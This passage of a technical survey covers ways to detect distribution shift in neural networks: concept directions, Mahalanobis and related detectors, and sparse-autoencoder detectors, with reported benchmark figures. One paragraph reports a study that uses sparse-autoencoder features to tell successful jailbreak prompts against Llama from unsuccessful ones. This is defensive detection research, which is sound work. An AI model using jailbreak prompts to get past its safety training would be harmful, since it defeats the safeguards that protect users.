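A blur detector flags blurred images even when blur is not new to the model. In CelebA, 8,362 of the 162,770 training faces (5.1%) are labelled "blurry", as are 5.1% of the test faces. A perfect blur detector would flag those test faces, although the model was trained on thousands of blurred faces.

The stream can still shift, for example if the share of blurred faces rises from 5% to 10%. A perfect detector would need about 230 independent faces to detect this rise with 90% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

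Hodge and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a system is designed to handle and the part of them that its model has learned. A European car's designers may intend it to recognise a rare local road sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn. That sign is new to the model but within the car's intended use, whereas a Chinese road sign is both new to the model and outside the intended use. Fog can fall into either group, depending on what the designers planned for, and the group can't be determined from the fog score alone.

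To flag only unfamiliar amounts of blur, an operator can set the threshold using all the training images, including the blurred ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag only images that score higher than about 99.9% of the training set. It would ignore amounts of blur common in training, but would still miss a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object.

An operator who mainly cares about mistakes can also fit directions to the model's errors. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) did this separately for each class, on a version of ImageNet with light Gaussian noise in 10% of the training images and half of the test images. The classifier's accuracy was 48.9% on the whole test set and 43.0% on the noisy half. Ranking images along the error directions picked out the noisy ones more reliably than ranking them by the classifier's confidence. Some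 of the images ranked hardest were clean, since noise was only one cause of the classifier's mistakes.

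## Finding unlabelled shifts with a set of concept directions

An operator can't fit a direction for a fault that nobody anticipated. One alternative is to fit directions for many ordinary concepts, such as "indoors", "grass" and "striped", and watch for unusual scores on any of them. If someone moves a camera from a street to a warehouse, the "indoors" scores should rise, even though the operator didn't anticipate the move.

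With 39 concepts, each input gets 39 projection scores. The operator needs a way to decide whether those scores, taken together, look normal.

### Comparing the scores with training data

For a stream of inputs, the simplest approach is to run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each concept's scores, comparing recent inputs with a reference set from the training distribution. But if the 39 tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, at least one would raise a false alarm 86% of the time.

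The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard but conservative. With 39 concepts, an alarm then requires at least one p-value below 0.0013. For 100 recent inputs and a much larger reference set, this raises the required gap from 0.14 to 0.19. The correction is stricter than necessary when concepts overlap, as "beard" and "mustache" do, because their tests tend to raise false alarms together.

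Separate tests can also miss changes in how concepts combine. Suppose half of the training images show a horse on grass and the other half show neither. In the new data, half show a horse without grass and half show grass without a horse. Each concept still appears in half of the images, so neither test has much to detect. A joint test compares whole lists of scores instead. A common one, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity function that is high for similar lists, and computes

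average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

The result is near zero when the two distributions match. According to Arnal and colleagues, joint tests don't necessarily do better in practice, and this one scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

For a single input, the operator can compare its concept scores with those typical of the predicted class. A high "grass" score is normal for a horse but odd for a bathtub. If the classifier labels an okapi "horse", the okapi's "striped" score may be far above the average for horses, which is a reason to distrust the label.

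Comparing images with a class's usual pattern also works without concepts. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the activations of photographs of Indian roads and measured how far other photographs departed from that average. Turkish roads departed consistently further than new photographs of Indian ones. With sleeping cats as the reference, the measure did not distinguish standing cats from sleeping ones. It also gives only one number per image, which isn't enough to tell whether the Turkish roads differ in their vegetation, vehicles or road markings, or just in the cameras that photographed them. Concept scores could help identify which of these changed.

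### Early concept-based methods

In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) proposed Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), which tests for shift in the outputs of a network trained to predict labelled concepts. They used two sets of computer-generated images. Each dSprites image shows a white square, ellipse or heart of varying size, rotation and position. Each 3dshapes image shows a coloured object in a coloured room.

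On dSprites, CBSD detected changes in the mix of sizes and in the mix of positions. An ordinary classifier named the shapes with 100% accuracy, but tests on its predicted labels never detected either change, even with 10,000 images. Tests on its class probabilities detected them only in some cases, with large samples. A network that only has to name shapes can discard their size and position, so its outputs may barely change when these do.

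CBSD's concept predictions were 87% to 88% accurate for position and 52% accurate for rotation. Prediction errors matter less for detecting shift than for describing a single image. If more shapes appear on the left, the network will still predict "left" more often, even if it is sometimes wrong.

To explain an alarm, CBSD divides each concept's test statistic by the sum over all concepts. If the statistics for shape, size and rotation are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.15, their shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. The ranking by share was right when Wijaya and colleagues changed a labelled concept. But when they added Gaussian noise, every concept shifted, with size and rotation among the most affected. Noise doesn't resize or rotate anything, so an operator who took the ranking as a diagnosis would look for the wrong fault. Because the shares always add up to 100%, CBSD attributes the whole shift to the listed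 concepts even if the true cause isn't among them.

These datasets also favoured the method because the labelled concepts included every property that varied in the original images, but nobody has such a complete list for photographs.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, asked how much of an existing detector's performance a set of concepts can account for. They projected each activation onto the concept directions, used a small network to rebuild the activation from the scores alone, and ran the detector on the result. Their measure, detection completeness, is

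(AUROC on rebuilt activations − 0.5) / (AUROC on original activations − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the concepts have preserved 75% of the detector's advantage over chance.

They tested five detectors on a classifier of 50 animal species, with photographs of places as the OOD inputs. The table compares directions learned only to preserve the classifier's accuracy with directions learned to preserve both that accuracy and the detector's behaviour.

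| Detector | Completeness, classifier only | Completeness, classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The directions in the middle column preserved 98% to 99% of the classifier's advantage over chance, but only 67% to 77% of the detectors' advantage. A set of concepts can therefore be almost enough for classification and still leave out much of what a detector uses. The better directions in the last column required a training set of OOD images, which operators may not have for a shift they did not anticipate.

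Choi and colleagues also wanted the concept scores to differ clearly between the images a detector accepts and those it rejects. They call this concept separability and measure it as

(m₁ − m₂)ᵀS⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average lists of scores and S measures the spread within the groups. This is a version of the squared signal-to-noise ratio for many scores at once. For the maximum-probability detector, including it in training raised their relative separability score from 0.69 to 2.53. The score reached 2.76 when they also trained the directions to preserve the detector's behaviour.

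They then explained individual decisions by comparing an image's scores with the average for correctly accepted images of the same predicted class. For example, the energy detector wrongly accepted a photograph from the places collection that the classifier had labelled "collie". The photograph's score for a concept they describe as "furry dog skin" was as high as that of ordinary collies, and it did show such fur, which makes the mistake more understandable.

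### Concepts from text

Collecting labelled examples for dozens of concepts is slow. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The paper fits a linear map from another vision network's activations to CLIP's image vectors. CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "indoors" then serves as a concept direction, without any example images of the concept.

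Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes. Scores for the concept "indoors" were higher on ObjectNet, and the difference was significant under a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They suggest keeping a bank of such concepts and automatically flagging any whose scores shift. However, they chose "indoors" already knowing how the two collections differed, so the result shows that the score can respond to a real shift, but not how often a large bank would identify the right concept or raise false alarms.

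Later work tracked concepts over time. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes each image's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of a few text-derived concept vectors. The paper tested this on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of cars from model years 1991 to 2012. Across model years, the average weights for "yellow" and "convertible" generally rose and fell with the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles.

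Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, repeated the study with scores from inside the network. They split CLIP's output into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head, and chose the five pairs whose directions best matched the text for each concept. The contributions had an average correlation with the true labels of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These are good results for scores that needed no labelled images, but they cover only two concepts, and neither study set an alarm threshold.

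Text-derived scores can also follow the class of an object instead of the concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a visible concept, in collections that included birds and monuments. CLIP's scores for the two groups were often almost identical, and the images without the concept scored higher in 40% to 50% of cases, which is close to guessing. A rise in the score for a bird's red crown might therefore mean only that a species known for red crowns has become more common. The score could also miss a change in which the species stays the same but the crowns are no longer visible.

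None of these five studies monitored classifier CAVs or PatCAVs:

| Study | Source of the concept scores |
|---|---|
| Wijaya and colleagues | Outputs of a network trained on labelled concepts |
| Choi and colleagues | Directions learned without concept labels |
| Moayeri and colleagues | Directions from CLIP's text network |
| *SpLiCE* | Weights on text-derived directions |
| Bu and Gandelsman | Contributions of components matched to text |

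The tests and class comparisons apply to CAV scores in the same way, but the published results may not carry over.

In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) come closer to using a set of CAVs, although their aim was to keep concept bottleneck models accurate after a shift. These classifiers use only projections onto a bank of concept vectors, which can be fitted CAVs. They argue that noise or blur should ideally leave the distribution of these scores unchanged, so that the predictions don't change either. A bank that met this ideal would be useless for detecting noise, but accuracy dropped under such corruptions in their tests, so real banks evidently don't meet it. They also list an incomplete set of concepts as a separate cause of failure, and their remedy includes learning extra directions from the new data.

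### Detectors that use the whole activation space

Other detectors skip the concepts and measure how unusual the whole activation is. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. For an activation a, a class mean μ and the covariance Σ within classes, the squared distance is

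(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)

The detector computes this for every class and uses the smallest result.

In the earlier worked example, clean photographs averaged (0, 0), both numbers had a variance of 1, and their correlation was 0.8. Noise moved the average photograph to (2, 0). A bright, clean scene might be at (2, 2), which is further from the clean mean in ordinary distance (2.8 compared with 2). But the two numbers usually rise together in clean photographs, so (2, 2) is less unusual than (2, 0). Its Mahalanobis distance is 2.1, compared with 3.3 for (2, 0).

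The second figure is also the signal-to-noise ratio of the best linear classifier in that example, 2/0.6. This isn't a coincidence. Of all linear scores, the one that puts an activation the most standard deviations from the mean has weights

Σ⁻¹(a − μ)

and that number of standard deviations is the Mahalanobis distance. The best classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), have the same form. The difference is that the classifier needs noisy examples to find μ₊, while the Mahalanobis detector in effect chooses a new best filter for every input.

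If μ₊ is known, comparing the distances to the two means gives the best classifier exactly:

d²(a, μ₋) − d²(a, μ₊) = 2a · Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) + constant

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the activations of each class form a cloud of the same shape around their mean. Activations for horses photographed by day and by night might instead form two separate clouds, with the mean in the empty space between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption. It divides each activation by its length and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training activation as the score, so an input that fell between the two clouds would count as unusual.

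Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined a measure of how unusual an activation is with the classifier's own uncertainty. They found the directions along which training activations vary most and measured the length of the part of a new activation that lies outside them (the residual). They multiplied this length by a constant to put it on the same scale as the classifier's raw class outputs (logits), then used it as the logit for an extra "unfamiliar" class, whose probability is the score.

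Suppose the outputs for cat, dog and horse are 5, 2 and 1, and the scaled residual is 4. The probability of "unfamiliar" is

e⁴ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹ + e⁴) = 26%

If the residual doubles, this rises to 95%. The residual adds information because a classifier's final layer can give zero weight to some directions, so an activation can move far along them without changing the class outputs.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared these detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers, mainly on semantic shift. The average FPR95 was 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 41.9% for ViM. Dividing activations by their length before computing the Mahalanobis distance lowered its average to 34.9%. Without this step, activations with small values tended to look normal whatever the image showed. With one CLIP-based classifier, the standard Mahalanobis detector did poorly on 14 of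 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, while the corrected version did poorly on none. These images included plain black ones, which a broken camera might well produce.

### Coverage and explanation

These detectors cover every direction, but an operator can't tell from a large Mahalanobis distance whether the camera has moved indoors or its lens is dirty. A set of concept directions can suggest the cause, but only for changes along those directions.

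When a change in 768 dimensions is randomly oriented, a single direction captures on average 1/768 of its squared length. A set of 39 independent directions captures on average 39/768, or about 5%. Measured by length instead, the set captures about 23% of the change, compared with 3.6% for a single direction.

Covering every direction also has a drawback, because each direction adds random variation to the score. Suppose normal activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The squared distance of a normal input from the mean is 768 on average, with a standard deviation of 39. A shift of 3.29 in one direction raises that average by only 10.8. The table gives approximate AUROCs for single inputs. The detector's score is the squared distance along the directions it uses, or the plain projection if it uses only one.

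| Directions used | Shift of 3.29 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direction of the shift | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 39 concepts that capture the whole shift | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 39 concepts, randomly oriented shift | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| All 768 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Using only the concept directions works better than using the whole space when the concepts capture the shift. But they are nearly useless for a randomly oriented shift unless it is very large, so the usefulness of concept scores depends on how real shifts are oriented.

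### Are concept scores enough?

One argument for concept scores is that real shifts do not move activations in random directions, as Rashtchian and colleagues' results on unseen kinds of noise suggested. Real shifts may well move activations along directions the network already uses for natural images.

An experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, supports this reply up to a point. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. They then split the 512 dimensions of the activations into the nine directions with the most variance and the other 503. The split is convenient because the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over such directions,

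y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y₅₁₂²/λ₅₁₂

where yᵢ is the activation's deviation from the mean along direction i and λᵢ is the normal variance there.

| Directions used | Detection AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 9 | 0.881 | 94.1% |
| Other 503 | 0.941 | 20.5% |
| All 512 | 0.939 | 94.1% |

The top nine directions are under 2% of the total but had an AUROC of 0.881. Under the assumptions of the previous table, a randomly oriented shift with an AUROC of 0.941 on the other 503 directions would have an AUROC of only about 0.58 on these nine. This shift clearly wasn't randomly oriented, since these nine directions detected much of it.

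But the other 503 directions did even better, although they were nearly useless for classification. Even a small deviation adds a lot to the squared distance if it lies along a direction that normally varies little. A deviation of 0.5 along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 25, while a deviation of 5 along a direction with variance 25 adds only 1. People tend to name concepts that help distinguish objects, so a set of named concepts could easily leave out these low-variance directions. The nine directions also had the most variance in the data, which may not be true of 39 concepts from someone's list. The experiment covers only one classifier and one kind of shift, but its result is consistent with the low detection completeness of the classifier-only concepts in Choi and colleagues' 2023 study.

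Concept scores therefore seem insufficient for detecting shifts in general, though they may be enough for shifts that mostly change named concepts, such as a move indoors. A sensible compromise is to detect shifts with the whole activation space and explain them with concept scores. Karmacharya and colleagues take a similar approach with sparse autoencoders, detecting shift by comparing whole sets of feature activations and using concept labels to interpret them.

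The operator can also check how much of a shift the concepts explain. To do this, they subtract the average reference activation from the average recent one and find the combination of concept directions closest to the difference. Suppose the difference has length 2 and the part along the concept directions has length 0.5. The concepts then account for 0.25/4, or about 6%, of its squared length. Since 39 random directions would account for about 5%, the operator should not trust the explanation, even if "indoors" had the largest change in score. If the figure were 60%, the named concepts would be a much better guide to what had changed. Both averages need many inputs, because random error in them spreads over all 768 dimensions and makes the explained share look smaller than it is.

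## Sparse autoencoder features as shift detectors

A set of named concepts covers only the changes that someone thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own directions, often thousands, from the activations, and people may name them afterwards. A detector can then check whether an input activates these directions in the usual way.

### The TopK autoencoder

A TopK SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation a by a matrix E, which gives one number per feature. It keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is the input's code. The decoder D holds one direction per feature and adds up the directions of the active ones, each multiplied by its number in the code. Leaving out constant offsets,

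z = TopK(Ea)

â = Dz

Training adjusts E and D to minimise the squared distance ‖a − â‖² between the original activation a and the rebuilt activation â, averaged over the training set.

The noisy photograph from earlier had the activation (3.6, 1.8). Suppose an SAE with four features gives it the numbers 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 2.5. With k = 2, only the 2 and the 2.5 remain. If the directions of these two features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the decoder returns

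2 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.5, 2)

The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

Without a limit on active features, an SAE with 2,048 features could perfectly reconstruct an activation of 768 numbers from meaningless directions. A small k favours directions that are useful for many images. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the code's entries instead of fixing k, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

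### Naming the features

Training an SAE requires no concept labels. To name a feature afterwards, Karmacharya and colleagues show GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activate it most strongly and ask for one sentence on what the feature responds to. Their instructions include sample answers such as "spiders on a spider web".

People choose a CAV's concept before they compute its direction, but they name an SAE feature after the SAE has learned it. In both cases, they have to check that the direction matches the concept. A feature named after spider webs might also respond, more weakly, to cracked glass, and the 25 images that activate it most strongly wouldn't show this. The features also depend on the training images, so if few of them show fog, the SAE may have no fog feature.

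Users also can't choose which concepts an ordinary SAE learns. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as passive, because people search the learned features to see whether the concept they want is there. It instead reserves part of the code for concepts the user chooses and leaves the rest to learn freely. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this method needs labels, which other models supply along with outlines of where each concept appears.

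Two SAEs trained on the same data but with different random starting weights learn different features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) cites evidence that the features as a whole still cover much the same space. A score that combines many features should therefore be more stable than the name or meaning of any one of them.

### SAID

Karmacharya and colleagues' detector is called SAID, for "Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection". They train one SAE on each of several layers of a finished image classifier, using the classifier's own training images. For every class and layer, they store the average code. When a new image arrives, SAID takes these steps:

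1. The classifier predicts a class.
2. Each SAE encodes the image's activation at its layer.
3. The detector computes the cosine similarity between each code and the predicted class's average code at that layer.
4. It averages the similarities over the layers and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

Suppose the average code for horses at one layer is (3, 4, 0, 0). A new horse with the code (4, 3, 0, 0) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. An okapi that the classifier labels "horse" might have the code (0, 3, 4, 0), which shares only one active feature with the average. Its similarity is 12/25, or 0.48. If the okapi scores 0.80 at a second layer, its final score is 0.64.

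Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other detectors on two classifiers trained on ImageNet. They tested semantic shift with eight collections of unfamiliar images. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance, the best of the others. Its FPR95 was 26.4%, compared with 33.9% for the lowest of the others. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, SAID barely led in AUROC, with 0.896 compared with 0.893 for ViM, and ViM had a slightly better FPR95, at 29.3% compared with 30.5%.

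The averages hide large differences between collections. The table gives AUROCs on ViT-B/16, and the best competitor varies from row to row.

| Unfamiliar images | SAID | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| NINCO (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.929 | 0.924 |
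| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 |
| COVID (chest X-rays) | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 0.982 | 0.950 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.986 | 0.947 |

SAID's advantage comes mostly from the last four rows, where the images belong to new classes and also look very different from ordinary photographs. The first two rows are more relevant to detecting an okapi among horses, and SAID performs as well as the best alternative on those. On ResNet-50, it was clearly worse on SSB-Hard, where its AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.725 for a detector that uses the classifier's largest raw output.

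The covariate shift tests used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES (photographs taken under different lighting and camera settings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes). SAID had the best average AUROC on both classifiers, again by a smaller margin on ResNet-50.

### Which layers show the shift

When Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the codes in two dimensions, corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones in the transformer's final layer. In the earlier layers 4 and 7, the two were easier to tell apart, and different types of corruption formed their own clusters.

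Such plots can mislead, but the AUROCs for single layers agree with them. ImageNet-C and Textures were easier to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO and ImageNet-R were easiest in the final one. Noise and blur are probably easier to detect in earlier layers because a classifier has to give a noisy image of a dog the same label as a clean one, which encourages its later layers to discard the noise. This explanation fits Rashtchian and colleagues' finding that SimCLR's last layer had lost much of the information about how an image had been altered.

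ImageNet-R is also an example of covariate shift, because a painted dog is still a dog, but the final layer detects this shift best. Knowing that a shift is covariate is therefore not enough to choose a layer.

Adding intermediate layers to the final one raised SAID's AUROC on every collection. A plain average over layers did about as well as more elaborate weightings. Some of these weightings helped with one kind of shift, but an operator would need to know which kind to expect.

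### How much the autoencoder adds

SAID differs from most of its competitors both in using SAEs and in using several layers. To separate these effects, Karmacharya and colleagues gave intermediate layers to two other detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector, which needs no SAE, improved more than SAID did, while a variant of Mahalanobis distance got worse in some cases. Much of SAID's lead may therefore come from the extra layers.

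They reply that SAID still has the higher AUROC in absolute terms. But the figures they cite are from the main comparison, where the nearest-neighbour detector appears to use only the last layer. A fairer test would give both detectors the same layers, or apply SAID's cosine score to the raw activations.

SAID has a practical advantage over nearest neighbours because it stores one average code per class and layer, rather than a large set of training activations that must be searched.

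The codes are also less sparse than the name suggests. For ViT-B/16, the SAEs had 2,048 features, and the number active at once, k, was 128 or 384. The higher setting uses 384 features to describe an activation of only 768 numbers. Detection performance improved as k grew and levelled off only beyond 448, so the codes that work best for detection have too many active features for a person to read as an explanation.

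### Do the names fit the images?

Karmacharya and colleagues tested the feature names on 200 ordinary ImageNet images and 200 shifted ones, running the test once for semantic shift and once for covariate shift. For each image, they took the three most active features at each layer and asked GPT-5.5 whether each feature's name applied. The names fitted the ordinary images more often than either kind of shifted image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

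This difference was partly to be expected, because the names describe ImageNet pictures and are likely to suit other ImageNet pictures better than X-rays or handwritten digits. The same model wrote and judged the names, and it was told to reject a name only when it clearly didn't fit, so people might have judged them differently.

The result for corrupted images is harder to use because detection worked best in earlier layers, but feature names failed to match the image most often in later ones. Karmacharya and colleagues warn that a mismatch in a late layer may result from an earlier change. If noise makes a late feature for gravel activate on a photograph of a dog, the operator can tell from the name "gravel" that something is wrong, but not that noise is the cause.

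### Class activation profiles

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses a similar idea with a single SAE on the final class-token activation of a vision transformer. The SAE has 7,680 features, ten times the length of the activation, and k is 128. The paper calls the average code of a class its "class activation profile".

Oh and colleagues found that each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had its own characteristic features. The 5% of features with the highest average activation for each class hardly overlapped with those of other classes, except between related classes such as breeds of cat. Unfamiliar images also activated the features of the class the classifier assigned them to. For example, plants that it mistook for a plant pot activated the plant-pot features, but more weakly than real plant pots did, and the activity was spread more evenly.

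The detector measures this flattening. It takes the top 15% of features in the predicted class's profile and rescales both the profile and the new image's values so that each adds up to 1. If Q is the rescaled profile and P the rescaled image, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose a class has the profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over three features. An ordinary member of the class with (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) scores 0.02, while an unfamiliar image with a flatter pattern of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.35. Because of the rescaling, an image scores exactly zero if all its features are half as active as usual but in the normal proportions. The detector therefore does not detect a change in overall activation strength, one of the two differences that Oh and colleagues observed.

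On ViT-B/16, the method had the lowest average FPR95 in Oh and colleagues' main comparison, at 41.0%. A variant of Mahalanobis distance was next, at 43.4%, but had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.876 compared with 0.873. The comparison slightly favors the method on FPR95, because the researchers chose the number of features and k partly to minimize FPR95 on these same test collections.

The method did less well elsewhere. On the Swin transformer, it beat the same Mahalanobis variant by only 0.3 percentage points in FPR95 and had a lower AUROC. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, ViM did better on both measures, with an FPR95 of 40.2% compared with 45.4% for this method.

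The supplement to *Sparsity as a Key* also includes Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's detector, which first divides activations by their length. Karmacharya and colleagues used the same five test collections and others, so their results can go in the same table. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector performed almost identically in the two studies, which suggests that the set-ups are comparable.

| Detector on ViT-B/16 | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
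|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| Class activation profiles | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.872 | 44.4% |

Mahalanobis++ uses only one layer and no SAE, yet it beats class activation profiles on both measures and nearly matches SAID. On this evidence, an operator who only wants to detect semantic shift has little reason to train an SAE.

The two SAE methods also work best with different measures for comparing codes. Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked best overall, but when Oh and colleagues tried it, FPR95 rose from 41.0% to 57.5%. The best measure apparently depends on the SAE and the layer, so an operator would have to test several measures.

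Oh and colleagues did not try to name individual features. Their method can show that an image fits its predicted class poorly, but not which visual property is missing.

### Pushing an activation towards its class

In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) detect unfamiliar medical images by slightly changing a classifier's activation and measuring how its output changes. They train an SAE on a transformer's final class-token activations and, for each class, find the 20 features with the highest average activation. They add up these features' decoder directions and rescale the sum to length 1 to get a class vector v. For a new image, they add a multiple of the predicted class's vector to the activation and measure how much the output for that class rises. A large rise means the image is probably unfamiliar.

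An image that responds strongly to "more horse" can be one that doesn't look like a horse to the model, because the transformer normalises the activation before the final classification. In simplified form, the normalisation divides the activation by its length, so only its direction matters. Suppose the class vector is (1, 0) and the class output is the first number after normalisation. An activation of (4, 0) already points along the class vector, so adding (1, 0) makes it (5, 0) and the output stays at 1. Adding (1, 0) to an activation of (0, 4) makes it (1, 4), and the output rises from 0 to 0.24.

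For a small push of size β, the change in this simplified version is approximately

(β / ‖a‖) × [w · v − (u · v)(u · w)]

where w is the class's weight vector and u is the activation divided by its length. The second term cancels the first when the activation already points along v. The formula also shows that short activations respond more strongly than long ones. Part of what the detector measures may therefore be the length of the activation, which is available without an SAE.

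Chhetri and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of medical image, leaving some classes out of training to use as unfamiliar ones. The table compares the method with the detector that had the highest AUROC among 12 alternatives.

| Images | Training images | AUROC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 63,520 | 0.937 | 0.902 |
| Tissue slides | 75,237 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| Endoscopy (Kvasir-v2) | 2,400 | 0.796 | 0.841 |

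They attribute the weak endoscopy result to the small training set, which gave the SAE poorer class directions even though they had first trained it on a much larger endoscopy collection. The results on those images also varied noticeably with the size of the push and the number of features. A hospital with only a few thousand images of its own may well have the same problem.

The researchers also showed a clinical expert the images that activated each feature most strongly, without saying which were familiar. The expert could usually say what the images had in common, such as the opening of the appendix or staining from bile, and picked out the unfamiliar images that the researchers had mixed in. This is better evidence for the features' meaning than a judgement by the model that named them. But the researchers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar images that barely activated the feature,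 so the test doesn't show how often real unfamiliar images would look out of place to a doctor.

### Counting active features in language models

Suresh and colleagues propose a simpler sign of shift, the number of active features, which they expect to be higher for unusual text. Their SAEs use a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed k, because a TopK SAE would use the same number of features for every activation.

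They first trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typos. They then added one typo to a growing share of the words in new stories. The number of different features active in layer 6 rose almost linearly. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

The small model read one character at a time, and the typos never changed the length of a word, so longer input can't explain the rise. Suresh and colleagues found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, but Llama reads text in chunks of several letters, and a typo can break a word into more chunks. This gives features more places to activate, so some of the increase may come from the extra chunks.

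Typos in only 5% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy on a standard set of exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0%. The feature count rose as accuracy fell, but this doesn't prove that the extra features caused the errors.

For a more sensitive score, Suresh and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error to a sum that gives more weight to rare features:

‖a − â‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. If a feature is active on 1% of training examples, an activation of 2 adds 9.2 to the score. The same activation adds nothing if the feature is active on half of them, and lowers the score by 4.4 if it is active on 90%.

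In the small model, the average score was 528 for clean stories and 569 for the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data, so the score would often miss a lightly misspelled passage. SAEs trained from three other random starting points gave nearly identical results, which supports the view that combined scores are stable even when individual features are not.

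Suresh and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They picked the 100 features most correlated with successful jailbreaks of Llama. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these features on average, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Picking the features this way made some gap inevitable, but successful prompts also activated more features overall.

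### Following features from layer to layer

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) learned which SAE features tend to follow one another through a language model's layers. They used this to recognise requests outside the subject the model was meant to handle. At each layer, they removed very common features and kept the ten most active of the rest. From texts within the subject, they estimated how often each feature at one layer occurred with each feature at the next. A new text scores high if its combinations are improbable. A combination with a probability of 0.2 adds −log 0.2, or 1.6, before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9.

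They compared this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text is under a copy of the model trained on the permitted subject than under the original model. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

| Task | SAE features | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One news topic against three others | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Newsgroup posts against film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 |
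| Requests outside 150 permitted kinds | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The SAE method did well on news topics but worse on the apparently easier task of recognising film reviews. Shaheen and Mendelson think the method failed on the third task because its 150 categories, such as particular banking questions, are finer than the distinctions between SAE features. A larger version of Gemma raised the AUROC on that task to 0.84.

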